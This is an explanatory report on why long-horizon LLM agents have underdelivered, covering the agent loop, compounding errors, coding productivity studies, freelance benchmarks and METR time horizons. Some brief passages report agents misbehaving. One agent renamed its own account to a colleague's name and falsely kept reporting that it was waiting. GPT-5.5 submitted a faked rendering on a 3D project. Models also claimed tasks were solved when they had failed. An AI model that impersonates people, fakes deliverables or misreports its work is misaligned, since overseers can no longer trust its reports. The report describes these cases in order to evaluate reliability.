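# Why long-horizon LLM agents have underdelivered in practice: reliability failures, compounding errors and the case for narrower tools

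## What is a long-horizon agent, and what was it expected to do?

A long-horizon agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that pursues a goal through many linked actions with little human checking. Given a goal such as fixing a bug in a program or booking a trip, it searches files, runs commands, fills in forms, reads the results and chooses its next step, rather than stopping after one answer as a chatbot does. Around the start of 2025, the companies that build these models began to present agents as the next stage of the technology, and some of their leaders forecast that agents would soon do the work of office staff.

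### The loop

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model outputs a request to use one of them. The harness carries out the request, adds the result (the observation) to the model's input, and calls the model again. One pass through this loop of reasoning, action and observation is a step. A run, also called a trajectory or episode in research papers, is one complete attempt at a task. It ends when the model signals that the goal is met, or when the harness cuts it off at a limit on steps, time or money.

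Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, December 2024) describes agents as "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks when it has a better harness, the software that runs this loop.

Writers do not agree on where the agent ends and the harness begins. Chen and colleagues define the agent as the model together with the prompting that turns its output into actions, and treat the harness as separate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent as the model plus its harness. OpenAI, in a January 2026 post about its coding product Codex, uses "agent" and "harness" for the same software. Vendors use the term "agent" even more loosely. *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match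 the hype* (Lazzaro, March 2025) described companies that applied it to fully autonomous systems and others that applied it to software following a script. The plainest usage, which also fits most of the evidence on long tasks, treats the agent as the language model choosing and carrying out actions in the loop, and the harness as everything around it.

### One run, step by step

Software repair is the clearest example, because anyone can check the result by running the program. SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each report, the agent gets the project as it stood just before people fixed the bug. A grader then checks the agent's work by running the tests that came with the human fix, which are hidden from the agent.

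In January 2025 Anthropic published a typical successful run by its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harness offered only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing, creating and editing files. The run began with a bug report that included instructions for reproducing the bug. The model listed the project's files to see how the code was laid out, then wrote and ran a short script that reproduced the bug. It changed the project's source code and ran the script again to check the fix. After 12 steps it decided the work was ready and submitted it, and the hidden tests passed.

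Each step in this run depended on the one before. If the script had triggered a different fault, the model would have fixed that fault, rerun the script without errors, and submitted the wrong fix with evidence that it worked.

Anthropic's engineers built the harness to catch some errors immediately. The editing tool replaces a passage only if that text appears exactly once in the file; otherwise it returns an error message, and the model tries again. The tool also requires full file paths, because models had lost track of their location after changing folders. But the harness returns no error when the model misreads the bug report. Anthropic found that the model often treated a task as solved when the hidden tests showed that it had failed.

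A run of twelve steps is short, since some of the runs that Anthropic examined took more than 100, and in others the model kept trying until it filled its context window. In nilenso's *Reference Tables*, which compare four models from 2025 on software tasks, the median run ranges from 29 steps for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What makes a task long

A long-horizon task is one whose outcome depends on many linked steps, so that early choices constrain later ones. Chen and colleagues define the horizon as the number of sequential decisions a task requires. Wang and colleagues think no single count is enough. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, produces runs of more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write), though each decision in it is simple. RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, instead sets a time limit of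 up to eight hours. A high step count can also reflect failure as well as difficulty, since repeated mistakes can turn a job of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Wang and colleagues therefore call a task long-horizon when the result depends on keeping track of information, respecting dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions.

One run they discuss shows why dependence matters more than length. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The run contained 98 actions over 22 minutes, but the outcome was decided by the only two that changed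 anything outside the agent, which were renaming the account and messaging the wrong person.

People often confuse a long horizon with long context or long-term memory. Context length is how much text a model can take in at once. Long-term memory means that the whole system keeps information available for later steps or sessions. As Chen and colleagues point out, each can occur without the others. A model that reads a 600-page contract and answers one question about it needs a long context but takes a single step. An assistant that remembers a customer's seating preference has memory, though it may never face a task longer than one reply. A harness can keep a model with a short context working for hundreds of steps by summarising the work so far, but the summaries may omit something that turns out to matter.

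Task length can also be measured without counting steps. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 50% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Forecasts that agents will do whole jobs rely heavily on this trend and on the assumption that a system able to handle month-long tasks could handle projects of any size by repeatedly planning, dividing up the work and correcting errors. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* disputes this assumption, drawing on the experience of one of the people who built what became Google Docs. It contrasts a project of one person-year with one of about a hundred, arguing that managing a large project brings complexity that the skills for smaller tasks do not cover.

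### One decision or many, a suggestion or an action

Most of the AI that companies used before agents made one decision at a time. A classifier is a model that assigns an input to a category or gives it a risk score. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a classifier sorts customer-service messages into general questions, refund requests and requests for technical support. If it sorts a message wrongly, one customer reaches the wrong desk, but the error doesn't affect the next message. An agent that handles the refund itself has to find the order, read the policy, decide whether the customer qualifies, send the money and write a reply. If it finds the wrong order, the payment will be wrong even if it does every later step correctly.

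A recommender system is a model that ranks items for a user, such as films, posts, products or adverts. It only suggests, and nothing further happens until the person clicks, but its suggestions can still do harm. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, uses social media feeds as his example of AI that works against its users' interests, because the algorithms serve people's short-term preferences so well that they override the long-term ones. A company can also connect a classifier directly to an action, for instance by blocking any card payment with a high fraud score. Even then, the model makes one decision, and people have fixed in advance what follows from it.

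A fixed workflow falls between tools such as classifiers and recommender systems and an agent that chooses its own steps. Programmers set the steps in advance, and a model carries out only some of them. For example, a program might have one model write an advert, check its length with ordinary code, and have a second model translate it. Classifiers, recommender systems, fixed workflows and agents with tight limits on what they may do are all narrower tools than an agent that chooses its own steps. Schluntz and Zhang advised developers to start with the simplest thing that works and to keep agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the steps.

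### What the companies expected

In January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, called agents "the new digital workforce" in his keynote at the CES trade show that month and predicted an industry worth trillions of dollars. *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, by Newport, quotes a more modest prediction from Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, that ChatGPT would move on to "doing things in the real world for you", such as paperwork and hotel bookings. The analyst firm Forrester expected agents to become the backbone of the knowledge economy.

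Altman's next essay, *Three Observations*, from February 2025, is more specific and more guarded. It asks readers to imagine a software agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days. The agent would need "lots of human supervision and direction" and would be surprisingly bad at some things. By June Altman was declaring part of the forecast met, writing that 2025 had brought agents capable of "real cognitive work" and that 2026 would likely bring systems that reach new insights.

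Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines a more ambitious forecast, Anthropic's prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work. The system Anthropic described would autonomously complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, "in the way a smart employee would".

The forecasts for 2026 kept this pitch, at least for software. At Davos in January, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that models might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, end to end. Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis was more careful. He expected coding and mathematics to yield first because people can verify the output, and natural science to take longer because it may require running experiments. He kept his estimate of a 50% chance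 of human-level AI by the end of the decade. Altman told developers the same month that an engineer's job was moving from writing code by hand to directing models that write it (Tarre, 2026, *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*). By May, Hassabis was telling Axios that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, and he described agents as a "practice run" for it (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

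### The warnings

The same companies raised doubts about reliability early on. In a December 2024 guide, Anthropic warned developers that autonomy brings higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors", and recommended extensive testing in sandboxed environments.

The best-known warning came from Demis Hassabis, who compared an AI model's errors to compound interest at a Google event in March 2025. Two news reports give his figures differently. ITPro's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis says AI isn’t a ‘silver bullet’* reports a 1% error rate over 50 to 100 steps, after which the result is "50/50". Computer Weekly's *DeepMind founder warns of compounding AI agent errors* reports a 1% error rate compounding over 5,000 steps. ITPro's version fits the arithmetic. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of a run without errors falls to one half after about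 69 steps and is almost zero after 5,000. Lazzaro repeated the less plausible 5,000-step figure that week in an article on customers' complaints.

Hassabis's point was also narrower than people usually take it to be. ITPro quotes him on a "world model", an internal simulation that a system uses to plan ahead, which he contrasted with chess and Go, where the rules supply a perfect simulation. A plan made many moves ahead in an imperfect simulation gets no correction along the way, but an agent in a loop sees a real result after every step, so it has a chance to notice that something has gone wrong. How well the compounding argument applies to agents depends on how often they notice.

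In a survey of more than 40 buyers of agents that March, the research firm CB Insights found that reliability was already the most common concern, named by nearly half.

### What "underdelivered" can mean

Agents can fall short of these forecasts in several ways, and each needs its own evidence. The simplest is that they finish fewer tasks than expected. Weil's forecast about hotel bookings and Amodei's about end-to-end engineering are both claims about finished work, and counting successful runs on jobs of a given length would test them. Chen and colleagues coined the term "horizon gap" for the difference between what a model can do in a single step and what it reliably completes over many steps.

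Altman's forecast about the output of companies concerns economic value, which can lag behind the number of tasks completed. An agent may complete thousands of tasks that are of little use to anyone, or save an engineer three hours of writing but require three hours of checking. Supervising agents, which Altman foresaw in February 2025, takes up time in the same way.

Trust is harder to define. Wang and colleagues borrow a definition from the engineering of critical computer systems, where a dependable system delivers service "that can justifiably be trusted" under stated conditions. An average success rate does not show whether an agent meets that standard. Suppose two agents each succeed nine times in ten, but one always fails on the same recognisable kind of job while the other fails at random. A manager can keep those jobs away from the first agent, but she has to check everything the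 second one does. Reliability in this sense means how consistently and predictably an agent succeeds.

An agent that stops to ask for help when it is unsure will finish fewer tasks but deserve more trust. The agent in the simulated software company neither finished its task nor earned trust, since it never started the server and left an account under the wrong name.

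## Where have agents delivered in practice, and where have they fallen short?

Agents have delivered most in software and mathematics, where a computer can check much of the result. On well-specified freelance projects, the best agents completed almost none acceptably in late 2025 and about two in five by November 2026. They do worse at jobs that depend on judgement, and in software the extra code they write has so far led to few extra products that anyone uses. It was fair to say in 2025 that agents had underdelivered almost everywhere. At the end of 2026, that is much truer of some kinds of work than others, and several figures that people still cite as evidence are more than a year old or measure something else.

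### Software

The best evidence on agents comes from software, because programmers took them up earlier than most other workers and programming tools log almost every change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

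The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Because a public target like this tempts people to split one change into two, He and colleagues checked the size of the changes. The median had grown from 35 lines to 61, and growth was fastest in new features and bug fixes.

It is unclear how much of the doubling AI caused. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after taking up AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the rise occurred across all developers at once in early 2026. Better models, automated reviewers and other changes may all have contributed, and the study's method cannot separate their effects. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output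 while light users gained nothing, though productive people may use the tools more. The average gain was 44% in code repositories started since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, too small to distinguish from zero. The company paid for unlimited use and had plenty of new code, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

With the extra changes, each reviewer handled about twice as many as before, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as review bots took over. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Quality could still be declining slowly, since a count of reversals misses defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that becomes hard to maintain.

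*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked how far the gains from AI coding tools carried beyond merged changes, towards products that people use. The study combined records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with data on which AI tools they used. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI.

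Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on tasks alone brought it to 180%. With all of these tools, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions that other people install).

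Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage with a model in which every stage of making software combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far one can replace the other is what economists call the elasticity of substitution, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. A simplified version of the model, with a single stage, shows the consequence. Let X be the code that reaches the stage and H the human effort there, and give the two equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

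output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Starting from X = H = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Raising output further requires more human effort.

The gain shrinks again when the software is released to the public. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own staff, where agents may well have helped more because internal tools have users waiting for them.

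In both studies, developers chose when to start using AI, so some may have started just before a busy few months. Randomised trials avoid this problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

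That result is now out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR does not trust these numbers and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, for fear of being randomly assigned to do it without AI. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour against $150 in the first trial, probably drove away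 more people. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

Giving everyone the same task avoids the problem of people withholding tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight working hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much either model speeds up work compared with using no AI.

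The slowdown of 2025 and the doubling of 2026 are more consistent than they seem. METR's first group worked on mature projects, and the older repositories in He and colleagues' study also gained little. Agents also improved a great deal between the two results. By 2026 AI was probably making most programmers faster, especially on new code, but nobody has measured the gain well. The evidence that this made software more useful is much weaker.

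### Paid remote work

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a hiring test. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which supplies training data for models, introduced it in October 2025 in *Remote Labor Index*. It consists of 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, together worth $144,000, in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

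The agent receives the client's brief and input files and has to deliver finished work in whatever formats the job requires. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, human evaluators judge every delivery, comparing it with the one a paid professional made. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, at a quality that a paying client would accept. Incomplete work earns no partial credit.

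The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Decoder reported the July scores, in which Claude Opus 4.8 came second with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 third with 6.3%. The November figure comes from Anthropic's comparisons for the launch of Fable 5.2, as reported in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 20.8%. The best score is now sixteen times the earlier 2.5%.

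Part of the July jump came from the harness and the spending limits. 新智元 describes a loop in which a second agent played a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project and the other new models $50, while the average project was worth $600. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because American export controls interrupted the test. Counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have lowered its score to 14.6%, still well ahead of the rest.

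The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with AI, but failed. The automated graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked rendering that could be detected only by opening the model file and inspecting the geometry. Buyers have the same difficulty, because even if an agent's work is good 41.3% of the time, someone with the right software and some professional knowledge has to determine which deliveries are good.

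Hinchcliffe rightly warns against reading the score as the share of jobs that AI can replace. The sample is selective, and its projects begin with a finished brief, which leaves out finding clients, agreeing on what they want and dealing with their complaints. The score has recently doubled about every three months, but it cannot do so for long because it stops at 100%. The Index does test the narrower forecast that agents would complete whole paid projects unaided, and that forecast clearly failed in 2025 and partly succeeded a year later.

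### Office work and customer service

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to hand his work over to AI, and it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the test that grew out of this attempt. It consists of jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to people. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

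That number means that the models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria, not that two-thirds of the jobs were fit to use. If a research plan lacks a third of what it needs, a colleague must work out what is missing before fixing it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is a small organisation whose staff do unusually analytical work, so an insurance office might see better or worse results.

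In longer simulated tests, results depend heavily on the choice of model. ORGWorld, a benchmark of nine-hour simulated workdays, requires agents to keep up with changing duties and follow company rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. A manager who gave up on agents after trying a cheap one may have judged that agent correctly but underestimated the field. Still, even Claude Fable 5.2 failed about three days in ten, a rate an employer would notice in a new hire.

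Companies already use agents in customer service, and the best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in the first month, which it equated to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant running, though many commentators took the change as proof that AI agents had failed. In November 2025 Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff.

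Commonwealth Bank of Australia had less success. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts, saying a new voice bot had reduced incoming calls by about 2,000 a week. The finance workers' union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and conceded that it still needed the roles.

Neither company has published how often its bot gives a wrong answer, so the evidence in both cases comes from company statements and, in Australia, a union's reply. The cases are also weak tests of the long-horizon claim, because a chat about a late payment takes a few minutes and a handful of steps, and each customer starts a new one. Both companies misjudged how many people they could do without once the bot had taken the easy questions.

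### The figures on cancelled projects

People cite three kinds of statistics as proof that agents have failed across business, but all three are weaker evidence than the studies of programmers.

In June 2025, the analyst firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor control of risks. That deadline is still a year away. The poll Gartner published with the forecast asked about 3,400 people how much their organisations were investing, so it provides no evidence about cancellations. Companies also cancel many ordinary software projects, so even if the forecast comes true, it will be hard to interpret without comparing the two cancellation rates.

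A more dramatic figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a summer 2025 report by MIT NANDA, a research initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Headlines reduced it to "95% of AI pilots fail". The report covers generative AI in general, including chatbots and writing tools, so even a sound measurement would reveal little about agents. The measurement also has problems, because the team relied on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 public projects, and counted a custom tool as successful if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

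The choice of denominator matters even more. Among the organisations in the report, 60% had considered such a tool, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had reached successful use. The remaining 95% includes every organisation that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, one in four succeeded, which is still poor but much better than 5%. About 40% of all the organisations had put general-purpose chatbots into use.

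In March 2025, buyers told CB Insights that reliability worried them most. They may well have been right, but a survey of opinion cannot show how often agents fail. Self-reports can also make agents look better than they are. The developers in METR's first trial thought they were faster, but timing showed they were slower. An executive who reports that agents have "transformed" a department is even further removed from the work than those developers were.

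### Research, and the limits of what a computer can check

In June 2025 Altman forecast that 2026 would likely bring systems that reach new insights, and in mathematics and physics it has. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions formally verified, AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. It also cites a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. The models also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles completed in the 1990s, in 30 hours, and Hinchcliffe puts the number of agents involved at roughly 1,000. This meant rewriting a known proof so that a computer can check it, which demands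 great care over a very long chain of steps but no new theorem.

Engineering has also produced long-horizon results. Anthropic's engineers used the same models to design three working electronic devices from scratch and to carry out software migrations (moving a large body of code to a new system) that they describe as otherwise infeasible. Agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. METR concluded in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

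Most of these successes came on tasks with verifiable results, such as proofs that a checker can accept or reject and migrated code that can be tested. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks like these and how it performs on open-ended ones. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they disagree with generalising from verifiable tasks to everything else. They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society, which fits what happened to the extra code in Demirer and colleagues' study.

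Their main evidence is an experiment in AI research itself. Benchmarks in this area had mostly set agents problems with checkable answers, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how good results on them prompted speculation that AI was about to automate its own development. The experiment's paper, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduces "shadow evaluations". The researchers took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so that the answers could not be in the agents' training data. They gave frontier agents the central question of each paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results.

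The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either research question, and the reviewers clearly rejected their papers. Their programming held up over six days of dependent steps, but they went wrong in choosing what to investigate and interpreting the results, where they had no test suite to detect their mistakes.

Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have spent months on a question may mark down an answer that takes a different approach from theirs. But METR's updated evaluations had similar results. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. MIT Technology Review's explanation is that developers have made their largest recent gains with reinforcement learning, in which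 a model practises a task many times and learns from a score. This works well when a program can compute the score, as it can for code and mathematics, but nobody has an equally easy way to score a research plan.

An open problem in mathematics can be easier for an agent than an ordinary research project, because everybody agrees on what would count as solving it. The same models still get some questions wrong that need no expertise. Kelly and colleagues' test includes a photograph of coffee mugs and the question of how many in front have no steam rising from them, and models from several companies got it wrong.

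The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against a simple version of the chasm. No program can compute whether an architect's drawing or a short animation is good enough for a client, yet the top score on such work rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that progress on checkable work was faster still, but nobody has measured the two on a common scale, so whether the gap is growing remains a matter of judgement. The difference between the freelance projects and the research questions may be the brief. A client's brief specifies what to deliver, and a second agent can check the work against it line by line, as the July harness did. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had a question and had to decide for themselves what a good answer would look like. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models and better harnesses.

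## How fast does the chance of success fall as a task gets longer?

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish only 37% of 100-step tasks if any wrong step ruined the result. On real software tasks, success falls faster at first than this calculation predicts and more slowly later. Nobody knows how long a task can be for the best agents to complete it 99% of the time, and reasonable estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

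### The arithmetic of independent steps

Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting the first step right is p. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and every further step multiplies the total by p again:

success = pⁿ

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
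|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To succeed on 90% of 100-step tasks, an agent needs a per-step success rate of p = 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%. To succeed as often on tasks ten times as long, it needs about a tenth of the error rate per step. At 99% per step, an agent would succeed on 75% of 29-step tasks and 46% of 78-step tasks, which are the lengths of the shortest and longest of nilenso's median runs.

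The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed. When fixing a bug, an agent is very unlikely to make a mistake listing the project's files, but it can easily misread the bug report. If nine steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average step succeeds 95% of the time. The formula then gives about a 60% chance of completing the whole task, but the true chance is 50%.

The formula also assumes that steps fail independently. If errors cluster in certain tasks, more tasks succeed than it predicts. For example, an agent that never errs on half its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half would average 99% per step. It would complete 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of the predicted 37%, because many of its errors would occur in tasks that had already failed.

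Not every wrong step is fatal, either. An agent that opens an irrelevant file loses only a little time. The formula's most important assumption is that nobody repairs a mistake. If the agent catches and fixes nine errors in ten, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Real agents do repair some of their errors, and having several copies of a model vote on each step can remove others. The formula is still a useful baseline, because any departure from it shows that at least one assumption has failed.

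### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length in human working time instead of steps, and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

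METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve is:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length t at which the chance of success is one half, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. With b = 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

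A two-hour horizon refers to how long people take to do a task, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people METR times come to each task without background, like new hires, so their two hours do not match two hours of an experienced employee's day. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

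Successes and failures also cluster heavily by task, even when the overall success rate is 50%. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The table gives 50% horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released the next month, comes from Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

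| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the test has too few long tasks to measure these agents well. Of the 228 tasks in the January suite, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

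METR has since added longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new estimates on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a working week" is approximate.

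The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. Counting the people who failed at a task, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the calculation cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

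None of these corrections accounts for the difference between test tasks and ordinary work. METR chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal, Naam put the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart for comparable models were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

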